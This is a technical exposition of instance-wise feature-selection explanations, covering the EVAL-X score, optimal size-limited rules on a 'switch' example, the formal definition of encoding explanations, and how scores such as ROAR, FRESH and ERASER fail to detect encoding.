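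KL divergence is never negative, so its average is zero only if it is zero almost everywhere, meaning for all x except a set with total probability zero. An explanation therefore reaches the maximum exactly when its selection is sufficient almost everywhere. Each row of the switch example has probability 1/8, so the selection must be sufficient for every row. The exception matters only for continuous inputs, where a rule could, for example, select the wrong inputs for patients whose temperature is exactly 37 °C, to infinitely many decimal places, without changing its average score.

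A similar result was already available for rules that select the same inputs every time. Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, start with the average log-probability that a predictive model gives to the labels, and split its negative into three parts:

- the entropy of the label given all the inputs;
- the mutual information between the label and the unselected inputs, given the selected ones;
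- the error of the model that makes the predictions.

For a fixed selection, the second part equals the average KL divergence above. Koller and Sahami proposed minimising the same quantity in 1996 because it seemed a sensible goal. Brown and colleagues show that minimising it follows from maximising the likelihood of the labels.

When the selection is fixed, the information in the selected inputs and the information still missing add up to the total. In the switch example, always selecting {x1, x3} provides 0.184 of the 0.368 available and leaves 0.184 missing.

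### Why size has to break the tie

Selecting all the inputs always gives the maximum EVAL-X score, so a high score doesn't guarantee a short explanation. In the switch example, each row where x1 and x2 differ has two sufficient selections, and each row where they are equal has three, counting the full set as well as the sufficient pairs. There are therefore 2⁴ × 3⁴ = 1,296 rules with the maximum score of −0.325, and only sixteen of them select just two inputs in every row.

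Jethani and colleagues therefore state the goal as a minimal set of inputs that leaves the label's distribution unchanged. A set must first be sufficient, and size is then used to choose among the sufficient sets. If every sufficient set is too long to read, the user needs a size limit or a penalty for each input.

### Choosing the best set one case at a time

Under a size limit, the best explanation can be chosen separately for each x. The probability q(y | x_v) depends on the data and on v, but not on what the rule selects for any other x. EVAL-X is therefore an average of terms, one for each x, and maximizing each term maximizes the average.

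In the switch example with at most one input, each of the eight rows has four choices: nothing, x1, x2 or x3. These combine into 4⁸ = 65,536 rules, but comparing the choices within each row requires computing only 32 divergences.

The procedure for a given x is:

1. Compute q(y | x), the probability of each label given all the inputs.
2. List every set v that the size limit allows.
3. For each v, compute q(y | x_v) and its KL divergence from q(y | x).
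4. Return the set with the smallest divergence. If several sets tie, return one with the fewest inputs.

With no size limit, step 2 lists every subset, and the procedure returns a smallest sufficient set.

Chen and colleagues state the same case-by-case rule for L2X, with the number of inputs fixed at exactly k, and interpret it in terms of data compression. An efficient code built from q(y | x_v) sends the label y in a message of length −log q(y | x_v), so the best selection makes the average message shortest. The KL divergence is the extra length caused by not seeing the other inputs.

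### The number of subsets

The procedure is simple but quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A set of d inputs has 2^d subsets, of which d! / (k!(d − k)!) have exactly k members. The table shows how many subsets the procedure would have to check in each case.

| Inputs | Sizes allowed | Subsets to check |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | any | 2,048 |
| 30 | at most 3 | 4,526 |
| 30 | any | 1,073,741,824 |
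| 49 | exactly 4 | 211,876 |
| 400 | exactly 10 | about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The last two rows match tasks from Chen and colleagues, who explained images of digits with four of 49 patches and movie reviews with ten of up to 400 words. Exhaustive search is feasible for the images but not for the reviews.

A size limit can also make the search harder in principle. In *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, Peña and Nilsson study how to choose one set of inputs for the whole population, judged by the error rate of the best possible classifier. They prove that if every combination of input values can occur and has a single most likely label, one can quickly find the smallest set that adds no errors by keeping each input whose removal from the full set would raise the error rate. For 30 inputs, this takes 30 tests.

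No such shortcut works in general for finding the best set of a given size. Peña and Nilsson show that any ordering of the subsets by error rate is possible, as long as adding inputs never increases the error rate. A search that skips even one set of that size might therefore miss the best one and return one that is arbitrarily worse. Finding the best ten of 30 inputs can require comparing all 30,045,015 sets of ten. This is the worst case, and real data often have enough structure for a partial search to do well.

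When we search separately for each case, adding inputs isn't even guaranteed to help. For (1, 0, 0), using x1 alone makes the prediction worse than using no inputs. A search therefore can't rule out a set just because one of its members looks harmful on its own.

### Estimating the probabilities

The procedure also needs q(y | x_v) for every set it checks, which in practice must be estimated from data. The most direct approach is to train a separate model for each subset. Jethani and colleagues instead train a single model, hiding each input with probability one half. The hidden inputs are chosen at random, so their pattern carries no information about the label. Every subset is equally likely to appear, and the log-probability score for each is highest when the model predicts q(y | x_v). A flexible enough model with enough data would therefore learn the right probabilities for all subsets.

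They tested this on three synthetic datasets with 11 inputs, few enough that they could also train all 2,048 separate models. They used both approaches to score the inputs selected by four explanation methods. The score measures how well the predictions rank positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The single model's scores were always lower, by up to 0.027. The same method came first under both approaches on each dataset, but the order of the two weakest methods differed on one dataset.

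Random hiding works less well as the number of inputs grows, because it rarely produces the small subsets needed for a short explanation. With 30 inputs, only about one random subset in 237,000 has three members or fewer. Puli and colleagues avoid this by training only on the subsets that their method can return as an explanation.

Estimation errors are more dangerous when the selection varies between cases. If the selection is fixed, a wrong forecast can only lower the average score, but a search that chooses a set for each case can favour sets whose errors raise it. Puli and colleagues give an extreme example in which y = x2 XOR x3, and x1 and x4 are noise. Suppose a badly trained model gives y = 1 a probability of 1 whenever its only input is x1, and a probability of 0 whenever its only input is x4. A rule that selects x1 when x2 XOR x3 is 1, and x4 otherwise, then gets a perfect score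 of zero. With the true probabilities it would score −0.693, the same as selecting nothing.

### Scores for the switch example

The switch example has none of these estimation problems because its probabilities are known exactly. In any row, y usually copies either x1 or x2, called here the copied input, and the other is the idle input. The divergence of each selection depends only on whether x1 and x2 are equal. The table gives these divergences, along with the EVAL-X score of a rule that makes the same kind of selection in every row. All values are calculated from the stated distribution, using natural logarithms.

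| Selection | Divergence if x1 = x2 | Divergence if x1 ≠ x2 | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 and x3 | 0 | 0 | −0.325 |
| x3 and the copied input | 0 | 0 | −0.325 |
| The copied input | 0.116 | 0.116 | −0.441 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 | 0.368 | −0.509 |
| x3 and the idle input | 0.368 | 0.368 | −0.693 |
| x3 | 0.368 | 0.368 | −0.693 |
| Nothing | 0.368 | 0.368 | −0.693 |
| The idle input | 0.116 | 0.794 | −0.780 |

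With no size limit, the best short explanation selects {x1, x3} when x3 = 1 and {x2, x3} when x3 = 0, which gives the maximum score of −0.325. Every fixed pair scores lower. Always selecting {x1, x3} includes the copied input in half the cases and the idle one in the other half, so the average score is (−0.325 − 0.693) / 2 = −0.509. Always selecting {x2, x3} gives the same score by symmetry, and the table shows that {x1, x2} does too.

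Among fixed single inputs, x1 and x2 each score −0.611, while x3 scores −0.693, which is no better than selecting nothing. A rule that varies its selection by row can do worse than selecting nothing. For example, selecting the idle input in every row scores −0.780, because the idle input points to the wrong label when x1 and x2 differ.

### The best explanation with one input

Now suppose an explanation may select at most one input. Puli and colleagues show that one of the best rules selects x1 when x3 = 1 and x2 when x3 = 0, so it selects the copied input in every row.

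To see why, take a row with x3 = 1. The label equals x1 with probability 0.9. Given x1 alone, the forecast puts a probability of 0.7 on that label and 0.3 on the other, so the expected score is

0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 = −0.441.

The alternatives are x2, x3 and nothing. If x2 equals x1, selecting it gives the same forecast and score. If x2 differs from x1, the forecast favours the less likely label, and the score falls to 0.9 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.7 = −1.119. Selecting x3 or nothing gives a forecast of 0.5 and a score of −0.693. So x1 is always at least as good as any other choice. The same argument, with x1 and x2 exchanged, covers the rows with x3 = 0. The rule therefore scores −0.441 overall, and no rule limited to one input can beat it.

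This rule is one of 2⁴ = 16 optimal one-input rules. In each of the four rows where x1 and x2 are equal, naming either one gives a score of −0.441, so both choices are optimal. The other four rows each have only one optimal choice. All 16 rules use x3 to choose between x1 and x2 when they differ, but none ever names x3.

Puli and colleagues ran an exhaustive one-input search on simulated data, including the version of the switch example with two extra noise inputs. The resulting explanation matched the x1-or-x2 rule on at least 80% of inputs. Ties help explain any mismatches in the version with noise inputs. There, x1 equals x2 half of the time, and tiny errors in the estimated probabilities can then decide which one the search returns. We should therefore expect some disagreement even from a search that works properly.

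Three slips in the paper's appendix could mislead a reader who tries to check these numbers:

- The calculation of the one-input score uses −log 0.7 and −log 0.3, which would make the result positive. The minus signs should not be there, and the stated total of about −0.44 is correct.
- The first expression for the best one-input rule leaves out the logarithm, so it describes the average probability instead of the EVAL-X score.
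- A later line sets the score of x1 when x3 = 1 equal to the score of x2 when x3 = 1. The second condition should be x3 = 0. As printed, the right-hand side would be −0.780.

None of these changes the conclusion.

One input chosen separately for each case scores −0.441, better than the best pair fixed in advance, which scores −0.509. The pair includes more information about each patient, but the choice of the single input is based on all three inputs, and x3 is used to avoid the misleading choice.

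The one-input rule also shows that EVAL-X differs from mutual information when the selection can vary. Chen and colleagues' proof for L2X treats the two as the same apart from a constant, the entropy of the label. For this rule, adding that entropy to the EVAL-X score gives 0.693 − 0.441 = 0.252. But the label agrees with the selected value 90% of the time, so the explanation carries 0.368 of information about the label, as much as all three inputs together. The EVAL-X score excludes the remaining 0.116 because a reader can get it only by working out why the rule chose that input. The case-by-case rule is therefore the right optimum for EVAL-X, but the proof doesn't establish that it is the only optimum for mutual information.

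### Charging for each input

Instead of setting a limit, the user can subtract a charge of λ for every selected input. The best rule then maximises

EVAL-X(e) − λ × (average number of inputs selected).

Jethani and colleagues train their explanation method with an objective of this form. It can also be minimized separately for each x, by choosing the set v with the smallest value of KL(q(y | x) ‖ q(y | x_v)) + λ|v|.

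In every row of the switch example, the best selection has a divergence of 0.368 with no inputs, 0.116 with one, and zero with two. The first input therefore reduces the divergence by 0.252, the second reduces it by 0.116, and a third doesn't reduce it further. Comparing these reductions with the penalty gives the best selection for each λ. These thresholds are again calculated from the stated distribution.

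| Charge per input | Best selection in every row | EVAL-X before the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 < λ < 0.116 | A sufficient pair | −0.325 |
| 0.116 < λ < 0.252 | One input, x1 or x2 | −0.441 |
| λ > 0.252 | Nothing | −0.693 |

At λ = 0.05, the objective is 0.10 for a pair, 0.116 + 0.05 = 0.166 for a single input, and 0.368 for no inputs. At λ = 0.15, the values are 0.30, 0.266 and 0.368, so the single input has the lowest. A penalty in the middle range therefore gives the same sixteen rules as a limit of one input, so it also leaves out x3.

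The number of inputs changes for all rows at once here only because both regimes are equally noisy. Suppose instead that when x3 = 0, y copies x2 with probability 0.7 rather than 0.9. The inputs then carry less information about y in that regime, so a second input improves the prediction less. With λ = 0.05, the best explanation selects two inputs in every row with x3 = 1 and only one in every row with x3 = 0. A size limit of two would allow the second input in both regimes, however little it improved the prediction.

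A per-input penalty λ can also skip a size. If y = x1 XOR x2, neither input alone raises the score, but together they raise it from −0.693 to zero. Selecting both is best if λ is below 0.347, half of that gain, and selecting neither is best if λ is higher. No value of λ makes a single input the best choice. In the switch example, by contrast, the first input raises the score more than the second does, so each size up to two is best for some range of λ.

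The thresholds depend on the probabilities, which a user usually doesn't know in advance. For their image experiments, Jethani and colleagues try several values of λ and keep the one that selects the fewest inputs with accuracy within 5% of that of a model that uses every input. Accuracy is easier to interpret than a gain in log-probability, but it can favour explanations that are too short. In the switch example, guessing the likelier label from the best single input is right 90% of the time, as often as guessing from all three. Adding the second input therefore doesn't improve accuracy, even though it raises the probability of the likelier label from 0.7 to 0.9.

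## Encoding explanations and the information they hide

Suppose a doctor wants to know which items in a patient's record indicate bacterial pneumonia rather than a common cold. Puli and colleagues imagine an explanation method that takes the whole record as input and selects the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it isn't. Neither is related to pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can diagnose the patient as accurately as the full record allows by noticing which of the two was selected.

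This is an encoding explanation, meaning that the choice of inputs encodes the label. The best one-input rule for the switch example has a milder form of this problem, because it uses x3 to choose between x1 and x2 but never shows x3.

Encoding also happens in practice. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to classify handwritten digits from a single pixel per image, and it was right 96% of the time. When they gave the same pixels to a separate model that had not been trained with L2X's selector, its accuracy was 11.4%, barely better than guessing. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. This code needs only ten positions, one for each digit, and each image has 784 pixels.

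### The selected values and the choice of inputs

An explanation includes both the selection and the values, so learning that it is (v, a) means learning that e(x) = v and that x_v = a. The selection indicator E_v equals 1 when the rule selects exactly v and 0 otherwise, so the probability of the label given the whole explanation is

q(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1).

A reader who considers only the values of the chosen inputs, as EVAL-X does, uses q(y | x_v = a) instead. The choice of inputs carries information about the label beyond those values exactly when the two probabilities differ.

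Puli and colleagues turn this into a definition. An explanation is encoding if there is a positive probability that it returns a selection v and values a for which

y is not independent of E_v, given x_v = a.

Requiring a positive probability excludes rules that go wrong only in cases with a total probability of zero. In the pneumonia example, knowing a patient's height doesn't change the probability of pneumonia. But also knowing that the rule selected height makes pneumonia likely, so the rule encodes.

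A few months earlier, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, had used the same equality to define label leakage. A rule has no label leakage if learning that it made a particular selection never changes the probability of the label given the selected values.

### Two conditions that together amount to encoding

Puli and colleagues prove a lemma, their Lemma 1, that makes the definition easier to check. An explanation encodes exactly when both of these conditions hold for some selection v, over a set of values a that comes up with positive probability:

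- The selected values don't settle the selection: q(E_v = 1 | x_v = a) is less than 1.
- The selection adds information about the label: q(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) differs from q(y | x_v = a, E_v = 0).

The proof has two parts. If the values determine the selection, E_v can only be 1 once they are known, and a constant is independent of everything. If E_v can still be 0 or 1, dependence means that the label's probabilities differ between E_v = 0 and E_v = 1. The face-value probability q(y | x_v = a) is a weighted average of those two probabilities, so it is wrong for the selected cases whenever they differ.

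A rule that always selects the same inputs fails the first condition, so it can't encode. Some rules that vary their selection also fail it. In the switch example, one such rule selects {x1, x3} when x3 = 1 and {x2, x3} when x3 = 0. Anyone who sees that x3 = 1 already knows that the rule would select {x1, x3}, so the selection adds no information.

The second condition excludes selections driven by noise. Without it, a method that chose at random between two equally good inputs would count as encoding. In the version of the switch example with two extra coin flips, x4 and x5, suppose a rule selects x1 when x4 = 1 and x2 when x4 = 0. A reader who sees x1 = 1 could not have predicted that the rule would select x1, so the first condition holds. But given x1 = 1, the probability that y = 1 is 0.7 whether x4 is 1 or 0. The selection reveals only x4, which is unrelated to the label, so the rule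 doesn't encode. Puli and colleagues give a similar example with continuous noise.

### Position-based, prediction-based and marginal encoding

Researchers had described several forms of encoding before anyone defined it formally. Jethani and colleagues described selections that encode the prediction and selections that leave out inputs whose only role is to control which other inputs matter. Puli and colleagues sort the known examples into three kinds and check each against the formal definition.

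In position-based encoding, the position of the selected input reveals the label, and the input's value is irrelevant. The pneumonia rule and the single-pixel digit classifier both work this way. Puli and colleagues check the definition on photographs of dogs and cats in which two corner pixels always show background. The rule selects the first pixel for a dog and the second for a cat. The first pixel's value is unrelated to the animal, so if we know only that value, the probability of a dog is the share of dogs in the data. Once we also know whether the rule selected that pixel, the probability is 1 or 0.

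Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give a text example in which a method returns a full stop when the prediction is positive and a comma when it is negative. They informally define an explanation as encoding the prediction if the method generates it from the predicted label alone. This definition covers their example but not a rule that chooses between x1 and x2 based on x3.

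In prediction-based encoding, the rule first predicts the likelier label from all the inputs, then selects the input that points most strongly to that label on its own. Puli and colleagues illustrate this with two forms of film review. One begins "My day was terrible" and then calls the film good or not great. The other first calls the film not great or terrible, then says the day was not great. Suppose the day was terrible and the film was not great. The rule uses "not great" to predict a negative review, then selects "terrible" because that word is stronger evidence of a bad review. A reader who sees only that the fourth word is "terrible" can't be sure that it describes the film. But the rule selects that word only when the review is negative, so its selection reveals the label.

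Hsia and colleagues built a rule like this for real film reviews. They calculated how much more often each word appears in reviews with one label than with the other. For each review, their rule returned the words most strongly associated with the predicted label, whether or not the model had relied on them.

Rules of this form don't always encode. Puli and colleagues prove that such a rule does if it selects some input k exactly when the full inputs give y = 1 a probability of at least ρ, and if the value of input k doesn't determine whether that probability reaches ρ. Given the value of input k, the probability that y = 1 is then at least ρ if the rule selected k and below ρ if it didn't, so the two probabilities differ, as Lemma 1 requires.

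In marginal encoding, the rule uses a switch input to choose which inputs to show, but doesn't show the switch. For example, a rule might show the cardiac image when troponin is abnormal and the chest X-ray otherwise, without showing the troponin result. Anyone who knows which image was selected then also knows whether troponin was abnormal. The rule encodes if the image itself doesn't reveal the troponin result and the probability of death still depends on that result once the image is known.

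Puli and colleagues show how confusing this can be with a noiseless version of the switch example, where y always equals x1 or x2. For x = (0, 1, 0), the explanation is x2 = 1 and the label is 1. For x = (0, 1, 1), the explanation is x1 = 0 and the label is 0. In the chest-pain case, these would be two patients with the same cardiac image and X-ray but opposite outcomes. One explanation shows only the X-ray and the other only the image, so the reader can't see why the outcomes differ. Ellinson and colleagues prove that some methods that learn to select and predict together are rewarded for hiding switches like this.

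The table shows one rule of each kind applied to the five-input version of the switch example. It also gives the probability, calculated from the stated distribution, that y = 1 when the value in the third column is known.

| Kind | Rule | Value seen | At face value | If the rule selected it | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based | x4 if y = 1 is likelier, otherwise x5 | x4 = 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
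| Prediction-based | Whichever of x1 and x2 favours the likelier label, or x1 if both do | x1 = 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Marginal | x1 if x3 = 1, otherwise x2 | x1 = 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

All three rules meet both conditions. With each one, a reader who knows the rule predicts as well as someone who sees every input. The kinds can also overlap, since the prediction-based and marginal rules in the table make the same selection whenever x1 and x2 differ.

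Puli and colleagues also checked rules of each kind by fitting decision trees to 1,000 samples. The trees' accuracy in predicting from the selected values whether the rule had made that selection was only 51% to 61%. In every case, the selection changed the probability of the label.

They argue that attention maps can also encode. Attention lets a neural network weight its inputs before combining them, and some methods present the most heavily weighted input as the explanation. Because the weights can depend on all the inputs, a network could put all its weight on x1 when x3 = 1 and on x2 when x3 = 0, without giving any weight to x3. Its attention map would be the marginal rule in the table.

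However, the paper's attention example doesn't satisfy the definition. In its data, x1 is nonzero only when the switch is on, and x2 is nonzero only when the switch is off. The reader can therefore use whichever value the map selects to tell how the switch is set, so Lemma 1's first condition fails.

### Why every optimal one-input explanation encodes

The marginal rule in the table is also the best one-input rule that Puli and colleagues give for the switch example. They compare two probabilities to show that it encodes. When x1 = 1, the probability that y = 1 is 0.9 if the rule selects x1, which means the switch is on, and 0.5 if it selects x2, which means the switch is off.

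The fifteen other optimal one-input rules also encode. They all select x1 for (1, 0, 1) but never for (1, 0, 0), the only row with x1 = 1 where y = 1 is unlikely. When one of these rules shows x1 = 1, the probability of y = 1 is therefore 0.9, while x1 = 1 alone gives only 0.7. A penalty per input that leads to the same sixteen rules has the same problem.

These rules give the reader better predictions than any fixed input does, so there is little to object to if the reader only wants a good guess. But an explanation should tell the reader what the prediction depended on, and these explanations never include x3. A hospital that relied on them might stop ordering troponin tests, and would then no longer know which image to trust. The reader would also have the wrong confidence in the label. When these rules show x1 = 1, the reader would infer from that value alone that y = 1 has a probability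 of 0.7, but it occurs 90% of the time.

### The best one-input explanation that does not encode

In the switch example, the best EVAL-X score a one-input explanation can get without encoding is −0.611, which a rule can reach by always selecting x1.

To see why no such rule can do better, suppose a rule returns the selection v with the values a. Among the cases that receive this explanation, the label follows q(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1). If the rule doesn't encode, this is the same as q(y | x_v = a), which is also the forecast that EVAL-X scores. The forecast is therefore exactly right for these cases, and its expected score is −H(y | x_v = a), the negative of the entropy that remains once the values are known. Averaging over all the explanations the rule returns gives

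EVAL-X(e) = −(average of H(y | x_v = a)).

If the rule selects at most one input, the remaining entropy is 0.611 when it selects x1 or x2 and 0.693 otherwise, so the average score can't exceed −0.611.

In the three-input version, the only rules that reach this bound are those that always select x1 or always select x2. The four rows with x1 = 1 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.7, and no smaller group of them has that average. A non-encoding rule that reaches the bound must therefore select x1 in all four rows or in none of them. The same is true for x1 = 0 and for each value of x2. If the rule selects x1 in every row with x1 = 1, it can't select x2 in every row with x2 = 0 or in every row with x2 = 1, so it can never select x2.

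The best one-input rules score −0.441, which is 0.17 higher than a rule that always selects x1. The extra score comes entirely from using x3 to choose which input to show, without showing x3 itself. Both kinds of rule give the reader a probability of 0.7 for the label that matches the selected value. The label matches 70% of the time if the rule always selects x1, and 90% of the time if it uses x3 to choose. Each match scores ln 0.7 and each mismatch scores ln 0.3, so moving 20% of cases from mismatch to match adds 0.2 × (ln 0.7 − ln 0.3), or 0.17.

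Oosterhuis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a stricter requirement. They say a rule has feature leakage if its selection reveals anything about the values of the inputs it leaves out, whether or not those values matter for the label. A rule has neither kind of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the inputs in that selection.

Suppose such a rule selects a single input and every combination of input values is possible. The probability of selecting x1 may depend only on x1, the probability of selecting x2 only on x2, and so on. These probabilities must add up to 1 for every case. If only x1 changes, only the probability of selecting x1 could change, but then the total would no longer be 1. So none of the probabilities can depend on the case. Oosterhuis and colleagues call this blind selection and acknowledge that it seems counterintuitive,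 since the point of choosing inputs separately for each case was to respond to the case.

### Why the unrestricted optimum never encodes

In the switch example, the problem disappears when the limit is two inputs instead of one. This follows from Theorem 1, the main positive result in the paper by Puli and colleagues. They prove in three steps that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score does not encode.

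1. An explanation reaches the maximum only if its selection is sufficient almost everywhere. So for almost every x where the rule selects v, q(y | x) = q(y | x_v).
2. Take all the cases where the rule selects v and the selected values are a. By the first step, the label has the same probability, q(y | x_v = a), in almost all of them. Its average over these cases is therefore q(y | x_v = a) too. But that average is q(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1).
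3. Learning that the rule selected v therefore doesn't change the probability of the label once the selected values are known. Either the values already settle the selection, or the label has the same probability when the rule selects something else. In both cases one of the conditions in Lemma 1 fails.

The rule can only pass on information that is in x, and the selected values already contain all the information in x about the label. In the switch example, the sixteen rules that always return a smallest sufficient pair reach the maximum, so none of them encodes.

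The theorem concerns the maximum over all explanations, including the one that selects every input. It guarantees nothing when a size limit prevents explanations from reaching that maximum, as a limit of one input does in the switch example.

A limit that is too low for sufficiency doesn't always lead to encoding. Suppose x1 and x2 are fair bits, and the probability that y = 1 is 0.9 for (1, 1), 0.8 for (1, 0), 0.2 for (0, 1) and 0.1 for (0, 0). Neither bit is sufficient alone. But x1 gives a probability of 0.85 or 0.15, which is within 0.05 of the true probability in every case, while x2 gives only 0.55 or 0.45. The best one-input rule always selects x1, so it can't encode. Encoding occurs in the switch example because the most useful input changes from case to case, and the input that determines the change doesn't fit within the limit.

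### What a non-encoding explanation promises

Puli and colleagues describe non-encoding explanations as having a "what you see is what you get" property, meaning that q(y | explanation) = q(y | x_v). A reader who predicts the label from the selected values alone does as well as one who also knows how the rule chose them. EVAL-X's score therefore counts all the information that a non-encoding explanation conveys about the label.

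A rule can avoid encoding and still select inputs that are no use for predicting the label. In the switch example, a rule that always selects x3 never encodes, but its readers can predict the label no better than a coin flip. A rule that doesn't encode can also leave out relevant inputs, as a rule that always selects x1 leaves out both x2 and the switch.

The paper also says that non-encoding explanations reveal "all the informative inputs they depend on", which is too strong. In the five-input version of the switch example, suppose a rule selects x4 when x3 = 1 and x5 when x3 = 0. The selection depends entirely on the switch, x3, which the reader never sees. But x3 doesn't help predict the label, either by itself or together with x4 or x5, so the probability that y = 1 stays at 0.5 and the rule doesn't encode. So a hidden input can determine a non-encoding selection even if the label depends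 on that input, as long as it doesn't help predict the label from the values shown.

Ruling out feature leakage as well would prevent this, because the selection could then reveal nothing about any hidden input. Oosterhuis and colleagues argue for the stricter standard with a small example in which y is the sum of two fair bits:

| x1 | x2 | Explanation | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x1 = 1 | 2 |
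| 0 | 1 | x2 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x2 = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

The rule never shows more than one bit, but each explanation occurs in only one row, so a reader who knows the rule can recover both bits and the label. By one argument, feature leakage also implies label leakage whenever the inputs are correlated with the label, so preventing one requires preventing the other.

An explanation can reveal the value of an unselected input without revealing anything more about the label. In the switch example, the rule that selects x3 and the copied input can be changed in one row so that it selects {x1, x2} for (1, 1, 1). The explanation x1 = 1, x3 = 1 then appears only for (1, 0, 1), so it reveals that x2 = 0. Although x2 is correlated with the label on its own, it adds nothing once x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 are known, so the probability of the label stays at 0.9. The changed rule is also one of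 the sixteen that always return a smallest sufficient pair, so the stricter standard would reject an explanation that predicts as well as possible with as few inputs as possible.

Whichever standard a reader prefers, a single explanation isn't enough to tell whether the rule that produced it meets that standard. In the switch example, the explanation x1 = 1 looks the same whether it comes from a rule that always selects x1 or from one that first uses x3 to decide which input to select. To tell these rules apart, someone has to see what the rule selects across many cases and test whether those selections predict the label.

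## Scores that rank explanations, and which of them detect encoding

Puli and colleagues define two standards for a score meant to detect encoding. A score weakly detects encoding if none of the explanations that reach the highest possible score are encoding. It strongly detects encoding if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

Weak detection is enough for someone who can search all explanations without a size limit and pick the one with the highest score. It doesn't help someone who has two imperfect explanations and wants to know which to trust, because it guarantees nothing about explanations that score below the maximum. Strong detection works in both situations.

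### Removing the selected inputs

The simplest scores are computed by hiding some of the inputs and running the original classifier on the rest. ERASER, a benchmark for text explanations, has two such scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness measures how far the classifier's confidence falls when the selected words are deleted. Sufficiency measures how close its confidence stays to its original value when only those words remain.

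Hsia and colleagues showed that a developer can easily inflate both scores. They wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that detects when words are missing from a review. The program passes ordinary reviews to the classifier, but reports full confidence when given only the selected words and none when given only the rest. Predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stay the same, yet comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention, and from 0.01 to 0.65 for words chosen at random.

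ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", avoids this problem by training a new model on the altered data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replace the pixels that a method ranks most important with an average colour, in both the training and test images. They then train a network from scratch and measure its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better explanation.

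Their network classified 76.7% of images correctly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered images still reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from its unfamiliarity with the altered images, not from lost information. When tested with retraining, three widely used methods for ranking pixels did no better than a random ranking.

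In ROAR, if several inputs carry the same information, the retrained classifier's accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, so Hooker and colleagues measure it at several levels of removal. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and a related score, ROAD.

ROAR also fails to detect encoding, even weakly, as the marginal rule from the switch example shows. That rule selects x1 when x3 = 1 and x2 when x3 = 0, so removing its selection leaves x3 and the idle input. The label doesn't depend on the idle input, and x3 alone doesn't help predict the label, so a retrained model can do no better than chance. This is the best possible ROAR result, the same as for selecting all three inputs.

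It also ranks this rule above a non-encoding rule that always selects x1. Under that second rule, the retrained model still has x2 and x3, and can predict the label well whenever x3 = 0.

### FRESH, read two ways

Puli and colleagues say a second method, FRESH, fails for the same reason. They say it predicts the label from the inputs the explanation did not select, as ROAR does, but deletes the selected inputs instead of masking them.

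*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) uses three components. A model trained on full documents gives each word an importance score, an extractor uses the scores to select a short snippet, and a separate classifier, trained and tested only on these snippets, predicts the label. Accurate predictions by this classifier count in the explanation's favour.

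The failure holds under either reading. The table gives the best average log-probability that a retrained model can reach in the five-input version of the switch example, calculated from the stated distribution. The last two columns differ in whether the model receives only the values or also which inputs they came from. The table includes both cases because cutting a snippet out of a document can lose the positions of its words.

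| Rule | From unselected inputs (lower is better) | From selected values alone (higher is better) | From selected values and positions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 and the copied input | −0.693 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| Marginal: the copied input | −0.693 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| Always x1 | −0.509 | −0.611 | −0.611 |
| Position-based: x4 if y = 1 is likelier, otherwise x5 | −0.325 | −0.693 | −0.325 |

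The marginal rule gets the best possible score in every column. Hiding the positions makes no difference, because y matches the displayed value 90% of the time, whichever input is displayed. The position-based rule is easier to catch because it gets the best score only when the model can see which input the rule chose. This fits a warning from Jethani and colleagues that a retrained model can learn a code hidden in the selection.

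Jain and colleagues call their explanations faithful because the final classifier had access to no other text, which is a narrower claim than freedom from encoding. The marginal rule's explanations are faithful in this sense too, because a model trained on the rule's output uses only the displayed value. But the extractor read x3 to decide which value to display, and Jain and colleagues say that the importance scores behind the extractor need not be faithful.

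### EVAL-X and its accuracy version

EVAL-X detects encoding weakly, since an explanation with the maximum score never encodes. It doesn't detect encoding strongly, because an explanation that encodes can score higher than one that doesn't. For example, the marginal rule encodes and scores −0.441, higher than always selecting x1 (−0.611) or always selecting x3 (−0.693), neither of which encodes.

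Even weak detection depends on log-probabilities. Jethani and colleagues proposed reporting the evaluator's accuracy and its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. In the switch example, someone who sees every input gives the likelier label a probability of 0.9, while someone who sees the marginal rule's selection and infers nothing from which inputs it chose gives it 0.7. Both favour the same label in every row, so both have an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.90. An encoding rule therefore ties for first place on both measures. Puli and colleagues also found such ties in their simulations.

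Researchers compare a method's own accuracy with its EVAL-X accuracy and look for a sharp drop. This comparison detected the encoding in the single-pixel digit classifier, whose accuracy collapsed, but it can miss cases where an explanation omits a hidden switch. In a synthetic test by Jethani and colleagues, INVASE, which trains its selector and predictor together, left out the switch in 59% of cases, yet its accuracy fell only from 71.3% to 66.8% under EVAL-X.

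Hsia and colleagues tested the comparison on their film-review rule, which returns the words most strongly associated with the predicted label, and counted a drop of more than 10% as detection. The underlying classifier was 92.5% accurate. EVAL-X accuracy was 61.5% for one word, 83.7% for ten and 92.4% for a hundred, so the comparison did not detect the rule when it returned ten or more words.

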